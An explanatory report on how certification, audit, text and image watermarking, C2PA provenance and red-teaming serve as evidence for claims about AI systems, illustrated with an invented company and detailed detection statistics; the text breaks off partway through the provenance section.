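# Standards for watermarking, content provenance and red-teaming as evidence in AI certification and audit

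## What do certification and audit need to know about an AI system?

Certification and audit are ways of checking what a company says about its products or itself. Makers of ordinary goods have been subject to both for decades, and customers and governments now want something similar for AI. Some of the evidence comes from watermarks (imperceptible signals in the content itself) and signed provenance records, which help show where a text or an image came from. Other evidence comes from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. An auditor has to know which claims each kind of evidence supports.

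Pellworth, an invented company, has a chatbot that writes text and makes images. Pellworth is the system's provider because it develops the chatbot and puts it on the market under its own name. It tells customers that it marks its outputs as AI-generated (the marking claim), that a detector can find the marks (the detection claim), that its model resists misuse (the misuse claim), and that the company manages risk properly (the management claim).

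The four claims a customer might check are about different things. A mark is in a file. Resistance to misuse is a property of a model together with its filters and settings. People in an organisation manage risk, and they can do it well or badly regardless of what the model produces on a given day.

### From a claim to a certificate

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out a common vocabulary for certification and audit in ISO/IEC 17000. Its umbrella term is conformity assessment, defined as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled" (ISO, 2020). The demonstration can also show that they are not fulfilled. A requirement is any stated need or expectation, and it may come from a regulation, a technical specification or a standard. A standard is a published document, agreed through a recognised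 body, that sets out requirements, methods or guidance.

A claim is a statement about an AI system, its maker or its output that evidence can support or refute. ISO has a separate standard for bodies that check claims, ISO/IEC 17029. The Bahamian standards bureau reproduces its text in a draft national version, BBSQ's *DBNS ISO/IEC 17029:2019* (2022), which states that a claim should be "clearly identifiable and capable of consistent evaluation or measurement". Pellworth's misuse claim meets neither condition, because it doesn't specify which version of the model it covers, what counts as misuse or how hard the attacker tries. A checkable replacement might be: "In October 2026 twenty testers, with two days each, failed to get a working phishing kit out of version 3.1."

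The rewording also changes the kind of check an assessor can make. Under ISO/IEC 17029, verification confirms that a claim about past events is true, while validation confirms only that a claim about a future use or outcome is plausible. "Our model resists misuse" is worded like a report, but customers read it as a prediction. The October version describes only what has already happened, so an assessor can verify it, though it is a much narrower claim.

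Evidence is anything an assessor can examine that makes a claim more or less credible, such as a log, a signed file, an interview or a test result. A test determines one or more characteristics of something by following a procedure. AI researchers also use the looser term "evaluation" for measuring and judging a system, which may combine several tests with an expert's interpretation of the results. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against set criteria, and according to ISO/IEC 17000 those criteria exist before the audit begins. Someone who explores Pellworth's chatbot without criteria set in advance and reports whatever looks alarming is not conducting an audit in ISO's sense, though the work may be very useful.

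Certification, if it happens, is the last step. In the Slovenian edition of the vocabulary, from SIST (2020), an assessor reviews the results, decides whether they demonstrate that the object meets the requirements, and issues a statement to that effect. The statement is a declaration if Pellworth issues it about itself, and certification if an independent body issues it. Under the standard, such a statement "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees". An audit can also end without a certificate, in a report to management or to a regulator.

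Accreditation, one level above certification, is formal recognition by an independent body that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a specific kind of assessment. India's accreditation board for certification bodies, NABCB, publishes the form it uses, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). For each requirement, the certifier notes which of its own documents meets it, and the board's assessors enter yes or no and their comments. ISO writes standards but, according to its *Conformity assessment*, does not certify anyone. The two international associations of accreditation bodies, IAF and ILAC, merged in 2026 to form Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, according to ANAB's *Expected Outcomes of Accredited Certification*.

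### Who does the assessing

ISO/IEC 17000 classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. In a first-party assessment, the provider assesses itself or its product. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a bank that tries to break Pellworth's chatbot before buying it. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

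If Pellworth hires an outside firm to attack its model, and the firm acts on Pellworth's behalf and under its control, the exercise is still first-party. Someone reading a press release about "external red-teaming" therefore still needs to know who could decide what the testers tried and what they reported. The standard lists regulators who enforce product law for consumers among its examples of second parties, although many people would consider a government inspector a typical independent outsider.

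Independence also differs from impartiality. ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. An independent certifier can still struggle to be impartial, since the company it assesses is also its client. The rules for certifiers in NABCB's checklist treat finances and contracts as possible threats to impartiality and bar certifiers from offering any management-system consultancy. These rules reduce the conflict of interest but don't eliminate it, because the company still pays the certifier.

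Different ISO standards govern different assessors. PJLA's *Conformity Assessment Schemes* (2026), a presentation from an accreditation body, lists the standards for six kinds of assessment, including inspection, the certification of persons and accreditation. Three of those standards matter for Pellworth, along with ISO/IEC 17029.

| Standard | Assessors it covers | What they issue | What Pellworth could bring them |
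|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | A certificate for the way an organisation works | The management claim |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | A certificate for the product or service | The misuse claim, if a scheme with usable requirements exists |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | A test report | The detection claim, as a measured rate |
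| ISO/IEC 17029 | Bodies that validate or verify claims | A statement on whether they can confirm the claim | A dated claim, such as "every image we made in November carried a mark" |

Some of these routes have been used much more than others. ISO's *Delivering supply chain confidence* presents ISO/IEC 17025 as the international reference for laboratories. The product-certification standard (ISO, 2012) has been in force for over a decade. Artificial intelligence appears in ISO/IEC 17029 only in a list of potential new applications, alongside construction technology and healthcare products.

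Each route can use results from the others. BBSQ's text gives the example of a product certifier who uses an audit of the producer's management system as one input, and a verifier may likewise draw on other assessments. But a certificate is not a claim that a body under ISO/IEC 17029 can verify. Pellworth could not use a certificate for its management system to get a verifier's confirmation that its chatbot is safe.

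### The organisation, the system and the single output

An assessor can examine Pellworth as an organisation, its chatbot as a system, or one image the chatbot made. Most confusion about AI certificates comes from treating an assessment of one as if it covered another.

The main standards for certifying organisations are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes. The one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. According to BSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1*, this kind of certification demonstrates that the management system conforms to the requirements, that the organisation has put it into effect, and that it can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives". The organisation sets these objectives itself, so a company can achieve them consistently even if it aims low on preventing misuse.

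The limits of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate are fairly uncontroversial. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes adding a security diagnosis to these audits, notes that conformity with the standard is separate from an evaluation of the AI system and does not certify a deployed system's safety or security. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) adds that the certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act. Certifiers' rules, as NABCB lists them, forbid a company from putting the management-system mark on a product or its packaging. ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement for AI certifiers, requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

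The certificate still has some bearing on the product. The food industry has had longer to think about this. IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, a joint statement on food-safety management, says that a certificate should give confidence in a company's ability to supply safe food consistently. It also warns that the food itself has not been certified and that recalls can still happen. Something similar seems right for Pellworth. A company with a working process for finding and fixing faults is probably a safer choice than one without, and a customer may reasonably take some confidence from that. But this evidence is indirect and cannot replace a test of the chatbot.

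A system assessment examines what the AI system does. The Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, which *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* contrasts with ISO/IEC 42001, has criteria for an application's technical characteristics, including reliability, fairness, and safety and security. The results apply to the version and configuration tested. If Pellworth replaces the model in June, a test from March describes a product it no longer sells. Its management system certificate continues, because certification runs on a three-year cycle with surveillance audits at least once a calendar year. Certified companies must tell their certifier about changes that may affect the management system, but the examples in the rules, which include new ownership, new sites and major changes to processes, do not include a new model version.

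*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes addressing the gap with two certificates, one for the management system and one for the product. This would at least stop people from mistaking one for the other, provided someone specifies what the product has to achieve.

A newspaper could not learn from either certificate whether the image on its desk came from Pellworth. For text, *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) points out that an organisation with ISO/IEC 42001 certification may still be unable to establish what the material claims in a given output rested on. Conversely, a readable mark on one image is good evidence about that image but hardly any evidence about the share of Pellworth's images that carry marks. Finding that share requires a sample, and the assessment is then of the system again.

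### Watermarks, provenance records and red-teaming

A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the content that a matching detector can find. In an image, it can be in the pixels. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes a method for text. Among the words that would fit at a given point, the model slightly favours those selected by a secret key. A detector with the same key counts the favoured words and, if the passage is long enough, judges whether the text came from the model. The signal is weaker where the model has little choice of words, as in computer code. Watermark standards cover how to embed such signals, or how to test whether they survive and how often detectors err. This evidence is relevant to the marking and detection claims, but Nemecek and colleagues make the important qualification that results for a published method do not carry over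 to the version a company has configured and deployed. Pellworth therefore cannot support its detection claim by citing somebody else's experiments with the same technique.

Content provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed. In the leading specification, C2PA, this record is called a manifest and is signed and attached to the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, lists content provenance as a response to fabrication, meaning the spread of synthetic media and forged records, which undermines the presumption that a digital file corresponds to a real event. Provenance standards specify the record's format, how to sign it and how to check the signature. A manifest is relevant to the marking claim because signed metadata counts as a form of marking. It is relevant to the detection claim only while it stays with the file, and software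 that strips metadata removes it.

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. A standard for it might cover how to choose testers, what they may try, and how to record and grade what they find. Red-teaming is the natural evidence for the misuse claim. One successful attack refutes an unqualified claim that the model cannot be misused in that way, but even a hundred failed attacks support the claim only as far as the testers were skilled, well equipped and free to try what they liked. Testers can also try to remove a watermark from an image or forge one, which provides evidence about the detection claim.

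This evidence counts differently for the management claim. An auditor of Pellworth's management system might ask for the red-team report and check that the company planned the exercise, assigned the findings to someone and followed them up. The report is then evidence that a process ran. A report of many successful attacks that Pellworth promptly fixed could be strong evidence for the management claim, even though it would refute the claim that the tested version resists misuse.

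### Methods and pass marks

Some standards specify how to measure something, and others set what result is good enough. Suppose a standard for testing image detectors specifies which images to use, how much to crop and compress them, and how to count the detections. A laboratory follows it with 1,000 marked images from Pellworth, and the detector finds 940. The true-positive rate, the share of marked items that the detector reports as marked, is 94%, but the method does not determine whether that is a pass or a fail.

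The pass mark must come from another source, such as a law, a contract or a certification scheme, which ISO defines as the rules that name the object, the requirements and the method of assessment. If a scheme requires 93%, the result is still uncertain, because with 1,000 images the sampling error means the true rate could be anywhere from about 92.5% to 95.5%. PJLA points out that when a customer wants a pass or fail result, the laboratory must apply a decision rule that accounts for measurement uncertainty. Pellworth's measured 94% passes under a rule that accepts the measured figure whenever the uncertainty is below two percentage points, but fails under a stricter rule that requires the whole range to be above 93%. If Pellworth had the same 94% with 4,000 images, the range would shrink to roughly 93.3% to 94.7%, and it would pass under either rule.

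Red-teaming is harder to treat this way. A standard can specify the exercise down to the number of testers and their hours, yet leave open how many successful attacks are too many, or whether one severe attack should be enough to fail the system. The number of successful attacks also depends on the testers' skill, so if the pass mark ignored skill, Pellworth could improve its chances of passing by hiring weak testers.

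## What can a watermark test prove?

Pellworth's claim that a detector can find the marks on its outputs is the easiest of its four claims to quantify. A watermark test looks for the signal tied to one secret key. A result's strength as evidence depends on the length and kind of content, how heavily people have edited it, and how common marked content is where the content was found.

### How a text watermark works

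A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey". Ordinarily, a random number determines which one the model picks. With a watermark, the model instead computes that number from a secret key and the preceding words.

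The best-documented method of this kind is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Google uses it in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. As Nemecek and colleagues describe the method, each token goes through four steps:

1. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
2. The software draws several candidate tokens according to those probabilities. The same token can come up more than once.
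3. From the key and the few tokens just before, the software computes a number for each candidate, called a g-value. These numbers look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with the key can compute them again.
4. The candidates enter a knockout tournament. In each pairing the one with the higher g-value goes through, and the overall winner goes into the text.

More tournament rounds give the key more influence over the choice of token. To test a text, the detector uses the same key to recompute every token's g-value and averages them, without needing the prompt. If g-values are 0 or 1 with equal chance, unmarked text averages about 0.5, because whoever wrote it chose the words without regard to the key. Marked text averages somewhat higher, because the tournament favoured tokens with high g-values.

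Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a technical post from December 2026, compares keyed randomness to a series of coin tosses generated from a secret number. Anyone who knows the number can reproduce the tosses. An ordinary coin would match twelve tosses in a row only about once in 4,096 attempts, so a long match is strong evidence that the tosses came from that number.

Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, give the size of the signal for the simplest tournament, with two candidates and one round. Let C be the probability that both draws produce the same token. Then the chance that the winning token has a g-value of 1 is

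$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1 - C}{4}$$

If both candidates are the same token, the tournament changes nothing, and the chance that the chosen token has a 1 stays at 50%. If they differ, the chance rises to 75%, because the tournament picks a token with a 1 whenever either candidate has one. When "overcast" and "grey" are the only options and equally likely, the candidates match half the time (C = 0.5), and the overall chance is 62.5%. When one word has a probability of 99%, the chance is only about 50.5%, almost indistinguishable from unmarked text.

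This kind of watermark need not make the text worse. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号*, an interview with the first author of OpenAI's watermarking paper, gives the example of a model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word keeps its original 50% chance. Once the provider has fixed a key, however, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike. OpenAI's method, textGrain, limits how much of the model's randomness the watermark may use.

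SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that changes the model's token probabilities. An older family of methods changes them too. In these methods, the key divides the vocabulary into a "green list" and the rest, and the software raises the scores of the green tokens. Both approaches leave a clearer signal but reduce the quality of the text, usually only slightly.

### Short texts and code

The detector tests for a small excess in an average, and averages over few tokens are noisy. In the one-round version, chance alone moves the average of 50 unmarked tokens by about 7 percentage points in either direction. The figure is about 3.5 points for 200 tokens and under 2 for 800. A watermark that adds 5 points is therefore hard to distinguish from chance in a short message but fairly clear in a long article. Real systems use more rounds and get more information from each token, but their results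 are still noisier on short texts.

In code, a model sometimes has only one correct continuation, as after "2 + 2 =", and a watermark that pushed it towards another would break the program. Anthropic says that it doesn't apply the watermark where the output has to be exact, so code generally carries less of it, though comments leave some room. Facts can also leave only one right word, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". If a user asks Claude to correct only the grammar of a letter, only the corrections can carry the mark, and there may be too few for a test to detect it.

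Much of the text Pellworth's customers might want to check, such as a product review or a two-line reply from customer service, is short, predictable or both.

### Marks in images

Image watermarks usually work differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one neural network (the encoder) slightly alters the pixels of a finished picture and another (the decoder) looks for the alteration. Google trains the pair to detect the mark even after everyday changes such as cropping, compression and photo filters, while limiting how visible the mark is. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, Google can use it with any image generator. By the time of the paper, Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames.

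An encoder of this kind always changes the output, unlike SynthID-Text in its gentler setting, so somebody has to check that people can't see the difference. Google asks outside raters to look for flaws in marked and unmarked images, and considers the mark invisible if there is no statistically significant difference in how often they find flaws in each. The mark can also carry a payload, a short hidden message that may identify the model or service that produced the image. A larger payload makes it harder to keep the mark both invisible and robust.

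Gowal and colleagues found black-and-white photographs, logos with a few flat colours and sparse drawings especially difficult to watermark. These images leave little room to hide a watermark, much as code does compared with other text. An auditor who tests Pellworth's detector only on colourful photographs could overestimate how well it works.

### Two kinds of error

A detector reports an item as marked when its score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the true-positive rate but also the false-positive rate, which is the share of unmarked items wrongly reported as marked. A detector that reported every image as marked would have a true-positive rate of 100%, so Pellworth's 94% for images means little until the company also states the false-positive rate.

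Researchers usually fix the false-positive rate first, often at 1% or 0.1%, and report the share of marked items that the detector finds at that rate. Some papers also report AUROC, which summarises performance over all thresholds and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Gowal and colleagues consider AUROC too insensitive for practical use, because they care about false-positive rates far below 1% and it mostly reflects the rest of the range. They also warn against using a different threshold for each kind of edited image. A company has to choose one threshold before it knows how a file has been edited, so tests that adjust the threshold afterwards make the detector look better than it will be in use.

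### An experiment on open models

Nemecek and colleagues ran one of the more informative tests of SynthID-Text in September 2026. They used Google's public code with two models that anyone can download, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave each model 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems. For each prompt, they generated a watermarked and an unwatermarked response from the same random seed (the number that starts the random draws), then a second unwatermarked response from a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked responses shows how much a model's output varies between runs without a watermark, which a critic could easily mistake for the watermark's effect.

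The watermark affected prose no more than a change of seed did. It changed a measure of the text's predictability by 0.3% on both models, while changing the seed moved that measure by 1.5% on Llama. When another model compared the responses without being told which were watermarked, it chose each kind almost equally often. On code, the share of programs that passed their tests was practically unchanged on Gemma (61.8% with the watermark and 61.4% without), but it fell from 63.8% to 60.7% on Llama. That is a real loss in quality, although much smaller than many users had feared when Anthropic announced its watermark.

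Detection was less impressive. With the threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector found 39% of watermarked prose texts at 200 tokens on both models. At 400 tokens it found 59% on Gemma and 56% on Llama. On code, the AUROC was near chance, at 0.55 and 0.57 on the two models. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark, so there was nothing in them to detect. Most programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens.

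Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average of the g-values. Google's public code also includes a detector that learns from examples, which might have done better on the same texts. The researchers tested only English prompts and only the setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged. These choices are reasonable for testing a method, but Pellworth's customers want to know about the chatbot they use.

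Suppose Pellworth builds its marking feature on SynthID-Text, which Google has open-sourced. The company still has to choose the number of tournament rounds, the setting, the threshold, and whether to switch the watermark off where the model has little choice. It also uses its own model, which may be more or less predictable than Gemma. Any of these could make detection better or worse than in the experiment, so the 39% for the method doesn't apply to Pellworth's deployment.

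Nemecek and colleagues sort the public arguments about watermarks by the evidence that would settle them. Outsiders can test a published method themselves and can inspect a deployed system's text for hidden characters. Such checks have supported Anthropic's assurance that Claude's watermark adds none. To test the deployed system's text quality and detection, outsiders need the provider to supply matching outputs with and without the watermark and a detector that reports its score. Nemecek and colleagues note that these would be inexpensive to produce. Claims about how a company handles its secret keys would need an independent audit.

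### What the providers have published

Providers can test their own deployments, and some have published results. OpenAI announced textGrain in October 2026 and warned in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* that text watermarking and detection "remain early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports that detection of OpenAI's text watermark drops to 17% after 25% of words change. 樊 adds that detection is noticeably worse on mathematics, where there is little choice of wording.

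| Provider | Published result for text | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 80% detected at 200 tokens and 95% at 400 | 1% false-positive target, unedited text on psychology |
| OpenAI | 92% detected before editing, 66% after changing 10% of the words, 17% after changing 25% | 400-token texts |
| Mistral | 91–95% detected at 256 tokens | 0.1% false-positive target, outputs of its ML4 model |
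| Google | No difference in user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses | A test of quality, run by Google; gives no detection rate |
| Anthropic | No impact on content, creativity or readability in internal tests | Gives no detection or error rates |

Mistral's result stands out because it combines a high detection rate with a false-positive target ten times lower than OpenAI's. Mistral compared its method with SynthID-Text and textGrain at settings where each method's repeated answers were about equally similar, and found that its own detected more. OpenAI says that textGrain "matched or exceeded" approaches such as SynthID, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Both statements can be true, but each company chose the models, texts and settings for a comparison that favored its own method. The size of the differences will be hard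 to judge until someone tests all three methods on the same material.

OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens and the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured came from tests with different models, subjects and detectors. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap, so the figures don't show that textGrain is twice as good.

Mistral has unusual evidence about false positives. Its detector uses a formula, rather than a collection of sample texts, to compute an upper limit on the probability that unmarked text would score as high as the tested text by chance. A computer has checked the proofs behind the method's guarantees. This is an advantage for Mistral's customers because it removes one source of doubt about the false-positive rate. But the proofs cover only the mathematics, so an assessor would still want to check that the software in use follows it and that the company keeps its keys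 secret.

Google's figure for Gemini comes from a very large live comparison, but a watermark could pass that test perfectly and still be undetectable. Anthropic describes the weaknesses of Claude's watermark clearly but doesn't quantify them. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, points out that as of late November 2026 most people had no way to test a text for the watermark. Assessors therefore have very little evidence for judging the detection claim for Claude.

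### How far to trust a positive result

Calculating the probability that a flagged text carries the watermark requires both error rates and the base rate, which is the share of tested texts that are watermarked.

Nemecek and colleagues measured a detector that, at 400 tokens, found roughly 57% of marked texts and wrongly flagged roughly 1% of unmarked ones. If a publisher ran a detector with these rates on 1,000 manuscripts, 100 of them marked, it would find 57 of the marked manuscripts and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900. A positive result would therefore be right for 57 of the 66 flagged manuscripts, or about 86% of the time.

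Now suppose that only one manuscript in a hundred carries the mark and the detector's error rates stay the same. Among 10,000 manuscripts, the detector finds 57 of the 100 marked ones but wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900. Only 57 of the 156 flagged manuscripts, about 37%, carry the mark, so most of the accused writers have been accused wrongly.

In general, if the base rate is b, the share of positive results that are right is

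$$\frac{\text{TPR} \times b}{\text{TPR} \times b + \text{FPR} \times (1 - b)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. When marked texts are rare, the false-positive rate matters far more than the true-positive rate. With one marked manuscript in a hundred, raising the true-positive rate from 57% to 95% would lift the share of correct positives only from 37% to 49%. If the detector instead had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and still found 57%, the share would be 85%. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a policy guide, considers even a 1% false-positive rate unlikely to be good enough for many practical uses, including education. The example bears that out for any school where few students hand in marked text.

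Negative results can also be wrong. Of the 934 manuscripts the detector clears in the first pile, 43 are watermarked. A publisher who wants a rough screen may accept that error rate, but a negative result would be a poor basis for certifying that a particular manuscript contains no AI text.

An auditor also can't tell how many replies were watermarked from the number flagged alone. Suppose she takes 1,000 replies of 400 tokens directly from Pellworth's chatbot, and the detector flags 570. She would expect that result if Pellworth marks every reply and the detector finds 57% of marked texts, but she would expect nearly the same result if Pellworth marks only 60% of its replies and the detector finds 95% of those. To distinguish the two cases, she needs to measure the true-positive rate separately, on texts that Pellworth's generation logs show to be marked.

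A correct positive shows that the text carries a particular provider's watermark, which makes it likely that the provider's model was involved at some point. Anthropic says that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude also carries the mark, even if a person wrote the original. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* warns that its detector may flag an entire document when only part of it is AI-generated. A headteacher who treats a positive result as proof that a student cheated is therefore going well beyond the evidence, even if the detector is working properly.

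A correct negative is even weaker evidence, because the text could come from a person, another company's model, or Pellworth's own model while the watermark was off. Commercial AI detectors try to cover these cases by looking for typical machine phrasing. They don't use a key, and their error rates can't be used to estimate those of a watermark detector.

### How much editing a mark can survive

People edit chatbot text, so the detection claim has little use unless it covers some editing. Delbianco and colleagues calculate how much editing the claim can cover in one simple case, where someone who doesn't know the key replaces each token independently with a fixed probability.

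The g-value of a token depends on the token itself and the tokens just before it, four of them in the usual SynthID-Text setup. Changing any of these five tokens removes the signal at that position, so one changed token can remove the signal at up to five positions. If 10% of tokens are replaced at random, all five are intact at about 59% of positions (0.9^5).

Let ε be the strength of the original signal (the excess over 0.5 in the average g-value), δ the share of tokens replaced, and h the length of the window. The signal left after editing, s, and the number of tokens that a detector then needs, n, are approximately

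$$s = \varepsilon \times (1-\delta)^{h+1}, \qquad n \approx \frac{K}{4s^2}$$

K depends on two error rates that the tester is willing to accept: the false-positive rate and the share of marked texts missed. Each rate corresponds to a value from the standard normal distribution, and K is the square of the sum of those two values. For a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, the values are 2.33 and 1.64, so K is about 15.8.

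The formula gives about 440 tokens for unedited text at a signal of 0.095, the stronger of the two that Delbianco and colleagues simulate. The figure rises to about 1,250 when 10% of the tokens are replaced and about 4,100 when 20% are replaced. Halving the signal strength quadruples each figure.

After 10% editing, 59% of the positions still carry the signal, but detection needs 2.9 times as much text. The detector cannot identify the intact positions, so it averages the damaged ones in with them, which adds noise without adding signal. A provider could easily overlook this noise and estimate that only about 1.7 times as much text is needed. In the simulations, this mistake overstated the tolerable amount of editing by a factor of 1.8 to 2. For a text of 4,000 tokens, it would have led a provider to promise that the mark survives 36% replacement, when the true limit was 20%. An assessor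 should ask how a provider arrived at a generous robustness figure.

The formula does not cover paraphrase, translation, or inserted and deleted words, so a provider has to measure their effects separately. According to a 2024 theorem, no watermark can withstand every quality-preserving removal attempt by a sufficiently capable attacker. Delbianco and colleagues reply that a provider can still claim that its watermark survives specific kinds and amounts of editing, and that others can test this claim.

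### A detector that can say "inconclusive"

A watermark detector that can only return yes or no will give a definite result even when a text is too short or too heavily edited to support one. Delbianco and colleagues propose three verdicts instead: "watermark supported," "not supported," and "inconclusive."

The provider collects two sets of reference texts, one with the watermark and one without. Both should resemble the disputed text in language, subject, length and amount of editing. The detector rules out that the disputed text is unmarked if very few unmarked reference texts score as high, and rules out that it is marked if very few marked ones score as low. If it rules out only one possibility, it reports the other. If it rules out both or neither, the result is inconclusive.

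The provider defines "hardly any" as a percentage, which can be different for each error. Delbianco and colleagues use 1% for wrongly attributing a text to the provider and 10% for wrongly excluding one, because they consider the first error worse. Suppose Pellworth has 500 unmarked reference texts and two of them score at least as high as the disputed text. Counting the disputed text itself, that is 3 out of 501, or 0.6%, which is below 1% and so rules out "unmarked". With fewer than 99 unmarked reference texts, the percentage would be above 1% even if none of them scored as high as the disputed text.

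This procedure keeps the error rates at the chosen levels on average, whatever the shape of the score distribution, provided that the disputed text is comparable to the reference texts. If it isn't, the error rates can be much higher. Delbianco and colleagues calibrated the method on unedited texts and tested it on marked texts with 15% of the tokens replaced. The share of marked texts that the detector wrongly excluded rose from about 10% to between 80% and almost 100%. Pellworth would create the same mismatch if it calibrated its detector on fresh output from the chatbot and then applied it to texts found on the internet.

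With suitable reference texts, when editing prevents the detector from confirming a watermark, the result is usually inconclusive. After 10% editing, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts of 200 tokens, and about two-thirds were inconclusive. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are asked to watermark text above that length. With the same amount of editing, the detector confirmed the watermark in 90% of marked texts of 3,200 tokens.

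These figures come from a simulation that used a miniature, one-round watermark and artificial word probabilities instead of a real language model, so they aren't a reliable guide to how Claude's or ChatGPT's watermark performs. OpenAI's figures, which fall from 92% to 66% after 10% editing at 400 tokens, suggest that a real system can do considerably better. Tests of real watermarks should still report text length, amount of editing and predictability together. In the simulation, two groups of texts with the same length and amount of editing had inconclusive rates of 5% and 52%, only because the model had less choice of words in the second group.

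Delbianco and colleagues would put all this in a certificate that the provider prepares before release:

| Field | What the provider would state |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the model, watermark and detector, and the period for which each key is in use |
| Population | Languages, subjects, lengths, predictability of the text, and exclusions |
| Reference texts | How the provider knows which texts carry the mark |
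| Quality | Effects on human preference, task scores, variety and speed |
| Robustness | Error rates and inconclusive results for each kind and amount of editing |
| Calibration | Number of reference texts, chosen error levels, and an expiry date |
| Interoperability | How authorised outsiders can submit texts and read the results |
| Security | Protection of keys, and tests against removal and forgery |
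| Monitoring | Signs that performance has changed, and what the provider does about them |

In ISO's terms, this document would be closer to a declaration than to certification, but it would give an independent assessor specific claims to check. For example, a laboratory could test, and might disprove, the claim that "our detector finds 90% of marked English news texts of at least 1,000 tokens with up to 10% of the words replaced, at a false-positive rate of 1%." The system field also prevents Pellworth from using last year's results for this year's model.

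### Watermarks as evidence in court

Courts have stricter requirements than most customers. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, a July 2026 preprint, Tamim and Khan tested three open-source watermarks: two green-list watermarks, KGW and Unigram, and an open-source version of SynthID-Text. They tested them against the Daubert criteria, which US federal judges use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence, and against a guide to digital forensics from NIST, the US standards agency. The Daubert criteria include whether a method has a known error rate and whether standards control its use.

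The detectors missed most of the marked texts even before anyone had edited them. Out of 30 texts per method, they detected 9 for KGW, 5 for Unigram and 6 for SynthID-Text. The SynthID-Text detector reported its other 24 results as uncertain. After the texts were reworded without changing their meaning, the detectors missed nearly all of the ones they had initially detected. Tamim and Khan concluded that all three methods failed on the known error rate and on controlling standards, though all three were testable and had been peer reviewed.

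However, the texts were only 50 tokens long, perhaps two or three sentences. Developers of these watermarks all agree that the marks work poorly on texts that short, so the miss rates are weak evidence of how well detection would work on a 2,000-token article. Thirty texts is also a small sample, and Google's production system may perform differently from the open-source version.

In Tamim and Khan's test, the SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 unmarked texts (5.4%), including a sentence commonly used for typing tests. They used a fixed threshold instead of setting one for a chosen false-positive rate, so a more careful setup could probably have reduced these errors. But a court would need to know that someone had taken that care with the detector in question. The other two detectors flagged none of 237 unmarked texts, but even that is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%. A laboratory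 would need to test thousands of unmarked texts to support a claimed false-positive rate of 0.1%.

Tamim and Khan also scored each method out of 60 for forensic readiness, with 40 as the pass mark for "conditionally ready". Unigram scored exactly 40 and passed, although its detector had missed 25 of 30 intact texts. Because the points are added together, high marks for peer review, documentation and efficiency can offset poor detection.

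## What does signed provenance prove, and who vouches for the signer?

A signed manifest allows a stricter check than a watermark detector's score because a signature either matches the data or it doesn't. This makes manifests attractive evidence for Pellworth's marking claim. But a signature is only as trustworthy as the key used to make it, and it covers less than many people assume.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body under the Linux Foundation, writes the specification for these manifests. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives the current version as 2.4. The specification covers the common image, video, audio and document formats.

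### One image, from the chatbot to a news desk

Suppose a customer asks Pellworth's chatbot for a picture of a flooded high street. The software that makes the manifest, which C2PA calls the claim generator, then takes these steps:

1. It writes several assertions, which are separate statements about the file. One records that the picture is new, and another that a generative model made it.
2. It computes a hash of the file, a short string of digits that comes out differently if anyone changes even one byte. The hash goes into an assertion too. C2PA calls it a hard binding because it ties the manifest to this exact file.
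3. It lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each.
4. It signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a signing certificate along with the name of the key's holder.
5. It can send a hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the time.
6. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the picture file.

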